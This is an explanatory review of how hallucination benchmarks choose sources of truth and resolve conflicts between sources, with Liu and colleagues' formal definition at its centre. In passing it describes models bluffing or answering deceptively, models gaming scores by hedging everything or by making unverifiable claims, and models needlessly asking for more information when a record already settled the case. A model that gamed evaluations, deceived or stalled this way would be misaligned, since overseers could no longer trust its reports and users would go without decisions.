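# Defining ground truth and resolving source conflicts in hallucination benchmarks for language models

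## Why can one answer count as a hallucination on one benchmark and not on another?

A hallucination is output from a language model that reads fluently but is false or lacks support in the material the model was working from. A hallucination benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a procedure for marking each answer as hallucinated or not. The result is usually a rate, which developers use to compare models and to judge methods meant to reduce hallucination. Much of the inconsistency between benchmarks arises because an answer can be true but unsupported, or supported but false, and benchmark designers have never agreed on which fault to count.

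*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model receives a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering, where the model gets no source text, might not, because the reply is true.

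The researchers disagree because their tasks use different standards of truth, not because either has misread anything. A summary is judged against its source document, so a summarizer that overruled the document would be a poor one. Open-domain question answering is judged against facts about the world, even if a passage in the input contradicts them. If the model had answered "221B Baker Street" instead, the labels would plausibly have swapped, though a lenient grader would take the question to be about the stories and accept the address.

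### The working vocabulary

What the model learned about Holmes in training is part of its parametric knowledge, which is everything it can state from training alone. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The passage is part of the context, which is all the text in the model's input, including instructions, the question and any documents. In the Holmes case, the parametric knowledge and the context disagree. They can also disagree in ordinary use, because many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents and adds them to the context before the model answers. Both the fetched documents and the parametric knowledge may be outdated or wrong.

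Most answers contain several statements, so many benchmark designers first split an answer into atomic claims, single statements that a grader can check one at a time. The Holmes reply contains two atomic claims, that he is fictional and that he has no real address. The passage conflicts with the second but neither supports nor denies the first, so even a grader who goes strictly by the passage must decide how to treat the first. The grader may be a person, but is now often an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the answer, instructions about what to count, and usually a reference answer.

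A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that nobody could determine the answer. Few designers would call a plain "I don't know" a hallucination, but the rules are less consistent in borderline cases. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, labels a wrong answer as an error and not a hallucination if the model expresses hesitation, but labels a wrong answer with a phrase such as "many people believe" as a factual hallucination. Two equally wrong answers to the same question can therefore get different labels because of how the model hedged.

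### From mistranslation to false belief

The word "hallucination" entered AI with a positive meaning. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces it to computer vision around 2000, where a program deliberately "hallucinated" extra pixels to sharpen a low-resolution image.

In research on text, "hallucination" meant a failure from the start. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material" and described a method for provoking them, mainly through small changes to the input sentence. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) later separated these provoked failures from "natural" ones, which occur on unaltered input. The term did not cover ordinary mistranslations, such as a wrong tense or noun. Applying it required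 no theory of truth, because anyone who read both languages could see that the output had nothing to do with the input.

Summarization researchers greatly broadened the definition of hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if the source document doesn't support every span of it, even if the unsupported span is true. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document count as supported.

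An example from Maynez and colleagues shows how strict this definition is. A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but never gives the year of the election. A fine-tuned GPT model and the journalist who wrote the BBC's own one-sentence summary both correctly added "2016", so both hallucinated under the definition. Maynez and colleagues called such true additions "factual hallucinations" and reported that the field had no consensus on whether to tolerate them. They argued for tolerating them when the summary is accurate given both the document and background knowledge.

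In a 2020 study, three trained annotators each marked hallucinations in five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four from different systems and one from the journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these added outside material, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. Accepting additions that were true but unsupported by the article would therefore have changed the counts very little. "Unsupported" was a decent stand-in for "false" at the time, but it becomes a worse one as models' background knowledge improves.

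The same work popularized the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) made standard. In one of the survey's examples, the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. This error is intrinsic because it contradicts the source. In another, the source reports that trials of COVID-19 vaccines have begun, and the summary adds that China has started its own. This addition is extrinsic because it may well be true but can't be checked against the source. The definitions have since changed. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that HalluLens, another 2025 benchmark, defines extrinsic hallucination in relation to the model's training data.

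| Usage | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Takes terms from the document and misrepresents them | Adds material that the document does not contain |
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | Goes beyond what the source can confirm or refute |
| HalluLens, according to Zhang and colleagues | Conflicts with the text in the context | Conflicts with the training data |

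The rows classify the same output differently. One system in the 2020 study called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the phrase recombines terms from the article, but their stated objection is only that the article does not confirm it. Under Ji and colleagues' contradiction test, it looks extrinsic. The correct "2016" is an extrinsic hallucination in the first two rows but presumably not a hallucination in the third, because a true and well-documented date is unlikely to conflict with the training data. Two papers can therefore both report an "extrinsic hallucination rate" but measure different things.

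Later, people began asking chat models questions without supplying a source document, and "hallucination" came to mean a false statement about the world. The appendix to the review by Maleki and colleagues, which lists definitions by year, shows this change. Almost every definition dated 2017 to 2020 refers to an input or a source. From 2021, there are entries that mention no source, such as the tendency of language models "to generate false statements", and one from 2023 compares the output with the training data instead.

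Ji and colleagues give a general definition of hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". For question answering, they treat world knowledge as the source, although it isn't provided. This broad use of "source" lets them keep a single definition, but what it measures changes from task to task.

The latest extension concerns agents, models that act over many steps, for instance by clicking through a website. Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a submit button that does not exist. Its action presupposes something false about the page, even though it has made no statement about a subject like history or geography. Zhang and colleagues describe a more serious case in a simulated workplace, where an agent has to send new passwords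 to two coworkers. It fails to open the second coworker's chat, so the first chat stays on the screen. The agent proceeds as if the switch had worked and sends the second coworker's password to the first.

Zhang et al. and Liu et al. agree that a bad action is not automatically a hallucinated one. An agent may perceive everything correctly and still go to the wrong page because it planned badly. They disagree about whether ignoring the task counts as hallucination. Zhang et al. count actions that violate the task instructions as one of three kinds of agent hallucination, along with actions that conflict with the agent's own history or with what it observes. Liu et al. classify it as an instruction-following error, rather than a hallucination, when an agent sees the page correctly but ignores its goal.

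### Faithfulness and factuality

The terms "faithfulness" and "factuality" distinguish the main senses of hallucination. Faithfulness is an output's agreement with the source text the model received, and factuality is its agreement with facts about the world. The "2016" in the Goldsmith summary is factual but not faithful. Conversely, if the article on the Ebola vaccine had misprinted the year of approval as 2021, a summary that repeated 2021 would be faithful but not factual.

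Ji and colleagues note that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes "faithfulness" and "factuality" mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues prefer to keep source knowledge and world knowledge apart, as the 2020 summarization study did. They also observe that tolerance for unfaithful content depends on the task. It is very low in summarization and in turning tables into text, but higher in open-ended conversation, where a partner who never went beyond the supplied facts would be dull.

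The distinction between faithfulness and factual accuracy also matters in question answering where the model has no source document. These benchmarks usually pair each question with a short reference answer. For the question "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?", the reference is "Jon Fosse". If a model replies "Jon Fosse, a Norwegian writer", a grader who checks faithfulness to the reference will find an unsupported claim, since the reference doesn't mention nationality, but a grader who checks facts will accept the answer because Fosse is Norwegian.

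Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) set out the possible cases in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. The two criteria agree on a bare correct answer, on a correct answer with a false detail added, and on a wrong answer. They disagree only when a correct answer includes a true detail that is missing from the answer key. Current models elaborate constantly, so this case is common.

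The team had a human annotator label 900 answers for factual correctness, following the reference first and consulting outside sources where the reference was not enough. Seven LLM judges then assessed the same answers under differently worded instructions. The contrast was starkest for 300 answers by Mistral-7B, a small open model. The annotator judged 147 of them factually correct. When told to check faithfulness to the reference, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 as hallucinated. With only the criterion in the prompt changed to factual correctness, it flagged 40.

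When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge, however, the labels were similar under both prompts, apparently because it read the strict wording loosely. But a reader who sees only the final hallucination rate cannot tell which criterion produced it. Valjakka and colleagues add that several well-known studies of hallucination detection base their labels on similarity to a reference answer, which they consider effectively the faithfulness criterion, even where the stated interest is in factual errors.

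### How inconsistent the usage is

Reviews of the literature suggest that these are not isolated slips. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases, retrieved 3,753 records and found 333 that define AI hallucination, directly or by citing someone else. They concluded that no consistent definition exists and that the characteristics attributed to hallucination sometimes contradict each other. The spread of fields helps to explain the inconsistency. They classed 82 of the papers under health and 88 under academia, against 19 under summarization and four under translation, and they found hardly any definitions from outside computer science before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most authors from other fields would have met the word through a chatbot that made things up without having been given a source document.

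The count has limits because the authors narrowed several of the searches by hand to keep them manageable, and because the definition in a paper's introduction may not match how its graders label answers.

Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 publications in natural language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) summarize the findings as further definitional drift and a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how the people affected experience it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, an audit of 91 papers, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) still found the term used inconsistently.

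### Truth, access and precedence

The taxonomies vary, but Müller and colleagues point out that every category in them describes a relation between the output and some reference. Liu and colleagues build a formal definition on this idea. In their analysis, anyone who labels hallucinations has already made three decisions, whether or not the benchmark's documentation mentions them.

Benchmarks differ in their source of truth, meaning what the grader checks claims against. It may be an article, an encyclopedia, the official list of Nobel laureates or the buttons actually present on a web page. They also differ in access, meaning how much of that source the model could see when it answered. A summarizer has the full article in its context, while a model that answers a question about Nobel laureates unaided has only its parametric knowledge. If the unaided model names Haruki Murakami, the answer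 is false, but the failure differs from that of a model that had the list in its context and misread it.

The third is precedence, the rule for which source prevails when two disagree. It is probably the easiest to overlook, because it matters only when sources conflict. In the Holmes case, the summarization researcher might take a position about truth, that nothing outside the passage counts, or one about precedence, that real-world facts count too but the passage outranks them. Either way, the reply gets the label "hallucination". If a designer admits both the passage and the world as sources without ranking them, the reply has no label, and whoever grades it will have to make up the rule on the spot.

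## What must a benchmark specify before it can label a hallucination?

Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should call an output a hallucination without first specifying the world it is supposed to match. Their paper (December 2025, revised June 2026) turns the decisions about truth, access and precedence into a formal definition. The idea is simpler than the notation, and chess, one of their examples, illustrates most of it.

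### The definition

The source of truth is the reference world, W, which Liu and colleagues write as a triple (S, H, R). S is the set of states the world could be in, H is the set of possible histories, such as earlier dialogue, instructions or logs, and R is a set of rules that determine which states are compatible with which histories. In chess, a state is an arrangement of pieces, a history is the list of moves so far, and the rules exclude any arrangement that those moves could not have produced.

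The other terms depend on the input x, the question or task given to the model. The view, V(W, x), is the part of the reference world that is relevant to x and available to the model. A chess benchmark might show the model only the current board, or the board and the full list of moves. The conflict policy, P, specifies how to resolve disagreements between sources within the view, for example by ranking a database above text in the context.

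Grading starts from the output, y. C(y) is the set of atomic claims in y that a user could observe. The truth function, T, gives each claim c one of three values: true, false or unknown. It depends on W and P, since a claim may be true by one source and false by another. The rule itself is short:

> An output y hallucinates, relative to W and P, if and only if C(y) contains a claim c with T(x, c) = false.

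A claim with the value "unknown" therefore never makes an output a hallucination, however baseless the claim is. A model that always declines to answer makes no claims about the subject, so it gets a perfect score. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 10,923 prompts across nine tasks, guards against this by also reporting how often a model answers and combining that rate with the hallucination score in a "utility score".

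The rule labels whole outputs, which penalizes longer answers. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being false, about 10% of five-claim answers would count as hallucinations, but about 64% of fifty-claim answers would. Ravichander and colleagues instead average the share of unsupported claims per answer, which would be 2% in both cases. Liu and colleagues treat individual claims as the hallucinations when they describe how to build a benchmark, so a designer who adopts their definition still has to choose which rate to report.

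The rule does not include V, so V can affect a label only through P, which works on the sources inside the view. An answer that names the wrong laureate therefore gets the same label whether the model misread a list or never saw one. The designer needs V to tell these two failures apart.

### Four cases

Liu and colleagues apply the definition to four tasks. Two of them, the Nobel question and the payment form, appeared in the discussion of usage above. The other two are an invented earnings report from a company called TechCorp, and a question about Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*.

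| Task | Reference world (W) | View (V) | Conflict policy (P) | Labels for some claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the TechCorp article | Facts in the article, which counts as complete and authoritative | The whole article | The article is the only source of truth | "Revenue was $2.1 billion": true. "TechCorp exceeded expectations": false |
| Name the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature | Real-world facts, with the official prize records decisive | Nothing beyond the question | Real-world facts override the model's memory | "Murakami won": false. "His novels explore alienation and surrealism": true |
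| Name the capital of Freedonia, using a retrieved page | The retrieved page plus general world knowledge | The retrieved page | Retrieved documents override parametric knowledge | "The capital is Freedstadt": false. "The population is two million": unknown |
| Click "Submit" on a payment form | The code of the web page, the instructions and the history | The code of the page | The page is the truth, and instructions cannot override it | "A Submit button exists": false |

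The labels depend more on judgment than the table suggests. In the Freedonia case, the retrieved page describes the country as fictional, with no real capital. Liu and colleagues mark the invented capital as false but the invented population as unknown, reasoning that nobody knows the population within the fiction. But Freedonia has no real population either, so a stricter grader could mark both claims as false. A grader who took the question to be about the film could mark both as unknown. To settle this, the designer has to specify not only W but also whether claims about Freedonia refer to the real world or to the story.

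The Nobel case fits the definition poorly for a different reason. P is supposed to reconcile sources within the view, but here the view is empty, and the stated policy ranks real-world facts above the model's memory, neither of which the model can look up. Liu and colleagues' summary of the case lists parametric memory as the view, although what a model remembers is not part of the reference world. In practice they use V for whatever information the model could draw on, which is useful to record even if it isn't quite what the formula defines.

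### A true fact that the article leaves out

Suppose a newspaper article reports that the Eiffel Tower closed on Monday because of a strike, and a model summarizes it as "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, closed on Monday because of a strike." The year is correct, but the article never mentions it. The summary's label depends on how the benchmark treats that added claim. If the summary gave the wrong year, the claim would be false as well as missing from the article.

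| Added claim | Article only, silence means unknown | Article only, silence means false | Real-world facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Opened in 1889" (correct) | Unknown: no hallucination | False: hallucination | True: no hallucination |
| "Opened in 1899" (wrong) | Unknown: no hallucination | False: hallucination | False: hallucination |

Only the last column separates the good addition from the bad one. If the article is the sole reference, a designer has to accept both or flag both. To accept accurate background but flag invented detail, the designer must include real-world facts in W, which is in effect what Maynez and colleagues recommended for summaries. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes another option, which uses two references in turn. A named entity counts as hallucinated if a reader could not infer it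 from the document, and hallucinated entities are then checked against world knowledge and labeled factual or non-factual. Under that scheme, "1889" would be a factual hallucination if it counted as an entity.

A source that contradicts a claim is different from one that doesn't address it. *FaithBench* (2024), a summarization benchmark, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell and a model that writes "water is odorless". The claim is true in the real world, but the passage contradicts it, so it is false in both article-only columns and no rule about silence is needed.

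The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" divide hallucinations in the same way. In the sense that Ji and colleagues made standard, T labels intrinsic hallucinations false and extrinsic ones unknown, because the source doesn't address them. The unified definition therefore doesn't count extrinsic hallucinations as hallucinations. This matters for the claim to have unified the field, because the definition reproduces the labels of Maynez and colleagues only if the benchmark's designer declares the source complete.

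Liu and colleagues do this in the TechCorp case, where R includes the statement that the article is a complete and authoritative description of events. In the model's summary, the chief executive praises the company's "strong performance", but the article reports only that she blamed supply chains for the shortfall. An executive could do both, so without the completeness rule the praise would look unknown rather than false. The paper's summary of the four cases shortens W to "source document", and a designer who copied that wording would end up with a weaker test than the one from 2020.

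### The closed-world assumption

In database theory, the rule that a claim is false if the source doesn't state it is called the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1977) named it in *On Closed World Data Bases* and contrasted it with the open-world assumption, which leaves such claims undecided. In his example, an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so a user concludes that the flight does not make that trip.

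A second example shows why the rule is convenient. Four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairings, and the database lists the four that exist. Suppose a user asks which teachers do not teach student B. Under the open-world assumption, the database cannot answer because it contains no negative facts. Someone would have to enter the eight missing pairings as explicit denials, and in a realistic database the denials would vastly outnumber the facts. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is the two teachers with no entry for B. Reiter made clear, however, that this rule presumes total knowledge of the domain.

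An airline knows all of its own flights, but no journalist knows everything about the Eiffel Tower, so an article that omits the year the tower opened is no evidence that it opened in some other year. When a summarization benchmark treats its source as complete, "false" can therefore only mean that the summarizer was not entitled to add the statement. That rule works well for judging summaries, but it is a poor way to tell users which statements are untrue.

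Reiter also showed that closure can produce contradictions. Suppose a source establishes only that either the minister or her deputy will resign. Neither resignation follows on its own, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts the source. He proved that consistent Horn databases, a restricted form that cannot state such alternatives, avoid this problem, but newspaper articles often state them. Reiter's rule applies to positive facts. If a grader instead marks every unsupported claim as false, and the source doesn't establish whether the tower opened in 1889, the grader will reject both "the tower opened in 1889" and "the tower did not open in 1889".

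Under a local closed-world assumption, the middle option, a claim missing from the source counts as false only if it concerns a kind of fact on a stated list. A benchmark could treat the strike article as complete about the strike but not about the tower's history. It would then label an invented number of strikers false and an opening year missing from the article unknown.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether language models can keep these rules apart. In one scenario, a record shows that some software passed its tests but never mentions approval. Deployment is allowed if the software has both passed its tests and been approved. The claim that the software may be deployed is "unknown" in an open world and "false" in a closed one. Under the local rule, it is "false" if permission to deploy is on the list of complete facts and "unknown" if not. The benchmark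 poses each of its 320 scenarios under all three rules and always states the rule in the prompt. The right answer changes with the rule in 192 of the scenarios.

Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model followed the rules. A program that always treats missing information the same way gets 70% of the prompts right, but it gets none of the 192 scenarios whose correct answer changes with the rule right under all three rules. Mistral Medium 3.5 answered 95.6% of the prompts correctly but got 78.5% of those scenarios right under all three rules. Under the local rule, it answered "false" in 57% of the cases where the list required it, and its usual mistake was to answer "unknown". Llama 4 Scout got 18.2% of the changing scenarios right under all three rules. Llama 4 Maverick got 99.3%, so the prompts were clear enough for a model to follow.

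The rule about silence also determines when abstention is correct. In a variant of the test, models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When a complete record already justified a denial, five of the six models still asked for more information in over a fifth of cases. A benchmark that rewards every "cannot be determined" answer as caution would have marked these mistakes as correct.

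If the designer doesn't say how to label claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, an LLM judge seems to apply its own rule. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied how scientific claims are checked against evidence. Their closed-world standard accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, and their open-world standard accepts a claim unless the evidence contradicts it. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash each standard, with and without an instruction to split claims into parts first. The open-world instructions made the model more permissive, and the closed-world ones made it stricter. With no instruction, its strictness was in between. Its acceptance of good and bad claims rose and fell together, which suggests that the wording changed its threshold but did little for its ability to tell good claims from bad. Two benchmarks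 could thus use the same judge on the same answers and report different hallucination rates because only one of them specified how to label claims the evidence doesn't settle.

### Whose rule is the conflict policy?

Liu and colleagues use the policy P in two ways. In their definition, P is the grader's rule for which source determines whether a claim is true. In their proposals for further research, they recommend also stating P to the model as a precondition for studying hallucination fairly, and they want tests of whether models can follow a stated policy or work out an unstated one.

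The policy a grader uses to resolve source conflicts can differ from what the model was told. For example, a customer-service model's context might contain a handbook that promises refunds in ten days and a newer web page that promises five. If the grader follows the newer source, it will label the answer "ten days" false. If nobody told the model about that policy, the label mostly reflects a failure to guess it. If the prompt told the model to trust the handbook, the answer gets that label even though the model followed its instructions. The label "false" indicates a mistake about the refunds only when the model and grader work from the same policy.

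In an experiment, changing the policy P that the grader applies can change the hallucination rate even if the model's outputs stay the same, while changing P in the prompt changes the outputs themselves. If a paper reports only that it "varied P", readers can't tell whether the model's behavior changed.

The Freedonia case shows that a written policy can fail to cover the conflict at hand. The user's question states that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York, but the retrieved page describes the country as fictional. The stated policy ranks retrieved documents above parametric knowledge, whereas here a retrieved document conflicts with the user. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model wrongly trusted the question over the evidence. That conclusion is surely sensible, but it relies on ranking retrieved documents above the user's claims, which their written policy does not do.

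### A wrong belief, a guess or a lie

Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. They exclude planning errors and what they call incentive or reward errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently because its training or prompt pushed it to.

The formal rule has no term for why a model gives a false answer. For example, a model that answers that Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize may have absorbed a false association between him and the prize. It may also have had no clear favorite and guessed, because training rewarded answers over abstentions, or it may have encoded Fosse as the winner and named Murakami because a prompt asked for a deceptive reply. The text is identical in each case, so C(y) is identical and T returns "false". All three answers are therefore hallucinations under the rule, although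 only the first fits the accompanying prose.

Liu and colleagues do not apply the exclusion consistently. When they explain how to build benchmarks, they write that a model with an excellent internal model of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements on partial information, which sounds very much like the incentive error they ruled out earlier. They add that such benchmarks test whether the model's stated claims conflict with the reference world. A test of outputs can apply only this second reading.

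Separating the cases would take evidence from outside the answer. A researcher could check whether the model still names Murakami when a wrong answer is penalized more than an abstention, or whether its internal activations favor Fosse. The distinction matters because more training data about Nobel laureates might fix a false association but would not stop a model from bluffing about the next topic. Some researchers explain hallucinations mainly through incentives and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A benchmark that scores only answers can report the rate of false claims relative to W and P and leave their cause open.

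### The checklist, and three benchmarks held against it

Liu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to specify the reference world (a document, a knowledge base, the state of an environment, or some combination), which part of it the model sees, and what policy the grader uses to resolve conflicts and assign "true", "false" and "unknown". Similarly, they ask companies that build applications to decide whether their reference is an internal database, the retrieved documents or the live state of a system. The cases above suggest that a benchmark should also state how it treats claims the reference doesn't address, and whether the model knows the policy.

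Liu and colleagues also use their scheme to rate existing benchmarks, including FavaBench, HALoGEN and HaluEval. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) introduced FavaBench, which contains 600 answers that ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models gave to 200 questions. Human annotators marked the faulty passages. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) combines 5,000 annotated ChatGPT answers with 30,000 examples of hallucinations deliberately generated using ChatGPT. The published descriptions cover the checklist items as follows.

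| Benchmark | Reference world | View | Conflict between sources | Claims nobody can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FavaBench | Web documents that a search ranks as most relevant | The question | The definition ranks no documents | Hallucinations |
| HALoGEN | One named source per task, such as the official index of Python packages | The supplied text in summarization and simplification, otherwise the question | Cannot arise for the grader, who has a single source | Hallucinations |
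| HaluEval (annotated answers) | What annotators find with a search engine | The question | Annotators judge for themselves, then vote | Hallucinations |

The last column is a problem for the unified definition, because all of these benchmarks count claims that T would label "unknown" as hallucinations. FavaBench allows a rough estimate of how many errors this affects. Mishra and colleagues sort errors into types, including "unverifiable" ones, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi enjoys singing to his family, and "subjective" ones, such as calling him the best player in the world. These two types make up 19.5% of the errors marked in ChatGPT's answers. A grader who followed Liu and colleagues strictly would presumably exclude nearly all of them.

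FavaBench also has a category for invented things, such as a "famous airplane kick" by Messi. Annotators can use it only if they conclude that the thing does not exist, presumably because a search turns up nothing. So the benchmark seems to apply a local closed-world assumption without naming it, since a famous kick counts as false if a search finds no trace of it, while a private habit counts only as unverifiable.

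The view column is easy to get wrong for FavaBench. The models under test wrote their answers from the question alone, and retrieval is part of the checking. The paper discusses retrieval at length because Mishra and colleagues also trained a detector that looks up documents. A reader who filed FavaBench under retrieval-augmented generation would misjudge what its error rates measure.

HaluEval uses different standards of truth for different tasks. For question answering, Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to write plausible but factually incorrect answers. For summarization, the planted hallucinations include "factual" ones, a term used elsewhere for additions that are true but unsupported by the document. The annotators of the 5,000 real answers could also mark a response as hallucinated because it was irrelevant, a fault unrelated to truth that no choice of W would capture. They flagged 977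 answers, or 19.5%, a total that combines false, unverifiable and irrelevant content.

HALoGEN comes closest to a full specification. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that truth can be plural and that data sources conflict, so they designate one source of truth for each task. They also state that in summarization and simplification, content that the text does not entail is a hallucination even if it is correct. Using a single source means the grader has no conflicts to resolve, but the model's parametric knowledge may still conflict with the text it is given.

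### Objections and conceded limits

Liu and colleagues object to relying on an answer key alone, largely because comparison with a fixed standard assumes a static context and a single reply. An agent's surroundings change while it works, so what was true of a web page at one step may be false at the next. In their view, an answer key is also a very small reference world, and whoever compiled it already decided which source to trust and on what date.

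The objection seems right for a question like the Nobel one, where an answer key with one name is enough and the formalism adds little. The case for a reference world is much stronger when answers are long. A model's commentary on a chess position might claim that White can capture Black's queen in one move. Nobody could list every such claim in advance, but a program can check each one against the board and the rules. Liu and colleagues later built the HalluWorld benchmark on this principle.

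Another objection is that summarization, question answering and web navigation differ too much to share a definition, so each task should have its own. Liu and colleagues reply that the existing definitions are instances of one template with different settings, so each task can keep its own standard and state it in common terms. This is persuasive for the source of truth, which varies from task to task while the form of the question stays the same. It is less persuasive for faults that are not false claims. HaluEval's irrelevant answers, FavaBench's opinions and the disregard for instructions that Zhang and colleagues count as hallucination in agents don't fit any setting of W. The proposal would therefore change what "hallucination" covers, and these researchers may reasonably object that they meant to include such faults.

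Liu and colleagues concede that the definition depends on extracting claims, that hedged claims fit it badly, and that a conflict policy can be subjective. The first limit is probably the most serious in practice, because T can label only extracted claims. Suppose the summary had attributed the closure to the strike, when the article attributed it to a storm and mentioned the strike only in passing. An extractor that produced "the tower closed on Monday" and "there was a strike" would give the grader two true claims and omit the false claim that the strike caused the closure.

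Evidence from Liu, Rao and colleagues suggests that models are prone to miss such errors. They constructed claims whose most prominent part is supported but whose error can be found only by combining several pieces of evidence, such as two trends in a chart. All eight proprietary models they tested rejected these claims less often than ordinary false claims on each of three datasets. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of the ordinary false claims but 60.6% of the constructed ones, while GPT-5.4 fell only from 92.5% to 87.7%. Giving the models the relevant facts one by one did not consistently improve their performance. They did better when the researchers also explained how the facts were related, which is information that splitting a text into atomic claims tends to discard.

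Hedges cause a different problem because they can make it unclear what is being claimed. "Murakami probably won" could be read as a claim that he won, which is false, or as a claim about probability, which the official list of laureates cannot confirm or refute. T has no value for "false, but offered with doubt", so the designer has to decide whether to strip the hedge before grading or exempt hedged claims. Stripping hedges penalizes models whose hedges reflect real uncertainty, but if hedged claims are exempt, a model can avoid penalties by putting "probably" in front of everything.

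Writing down a subjective ranking of sources does not make it correct. When two medical bodies publish conflicting guidelines, a designer who ranks one above the other makes a judgment that a competent doctor might reject. If another designer ranks them the other way, the same answer about a drug dose would be a hallucination under one policy and correct under the other, even though both policies are explicit.

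## What can serve as the source of truth?

A benchmark designer must decide which sources to admit before ranking them. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a comparison of hallucination-detection benchmarks, sorts the possible evidence into text supplied with the question, search results, and world knowledge as of some date. Liu and colleagues also allow databases, formal grammars and simulators. Most benchmarks use one of a few references, and each tends to produce a different kind of wrong label.

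### A supplied document

The simplest reference is a document in the model's own context, because the checker already has all the evidence and only has to read it. RAGTruth (2024) and Google's FACTS Grounding (2025) both work this way. RAGTruth uses human annotators to mark the parts of an answer that conflict with the supplied material or go beyond it, while FACTS Grounding uses LLM judges to give one verdict on the whole response.

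The main risk is that the checker overlooks something. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 1,650 examples from DeFacto, an older dataset of text checked against source documents, and found many errors that the original annotators had missed. A language model proposed further errors, and human annotators accepted or rejected them. The number of marked errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Under the old labels, a detector that found one of the extra errors would have lost points for a false alarm. The new labels are surely better, though still incomplete if there are errors that neither the model nor the annotators noticed.

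A document can also be wrong, and a model then gets full marks for repeating the mistake, as with the misprinted vaccine date.

### A fixed encyclopedia

Many questions come without a document, so the designer has to supply a reference that the model doesn't see. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used English Wikipedia in *FActScore*. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people, split each biography into atomic claims, and had annotators look up every claim. A system's FActScore is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI 71.5%. Perplexity AI is a search product, so it could in principle have copied the right page.

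Min and colleagues rejected the idea of a single global truth and defined the score relative to a source that users consider trustworthy. They explicitly assumed that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies partly because biographies and Wikipedia roughly satisfy these assumptions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumptions.

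Annotators are too slow for large comparisons, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. A program retrieves Wikipedia passages, and a language model judges each claim against them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, point out that this version checks claims against a single page. In their example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. That fact is on the film's page but not on Flaherty's, so the automatic version marks a true claim as unsupported.

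### Claims the reference does not contain

Gaps in the reference can change a score more than false claims do. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and the reference supports six, contradicts one, and doesn't mention the other three. The error rate is 10% if only contradictions count as errors, and 40% if unmentioned claims count too. If the grader drops unmentioned claims from the calculation, the rate is 1 in 7, or about 14%.

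If the designer switches to a larger reference that supports two of the three absent claims, two of the three rates fall even though the answer is the same.

| Reference | Supported, contradicted, absent | Only contradictions count | Absence counts as error | Absent claims dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 6, 1, 3 | 10% | 40% | 14% |
| Larger | 8, 1, 1 | 10% | 20% | 11% |

Counting a claim as an error because the reference doesn't mention it therefore measures the reference's coverage as well as the model's accuracy. A model will seem to hallucinate more about people with short Wikipedia pages, even if its claims about them are just as accurate. If the benchmark ignores such claims instead, a model can improve its score by replacing checkable details with ones nobody has written down, such as the songs a footballer sings at home.

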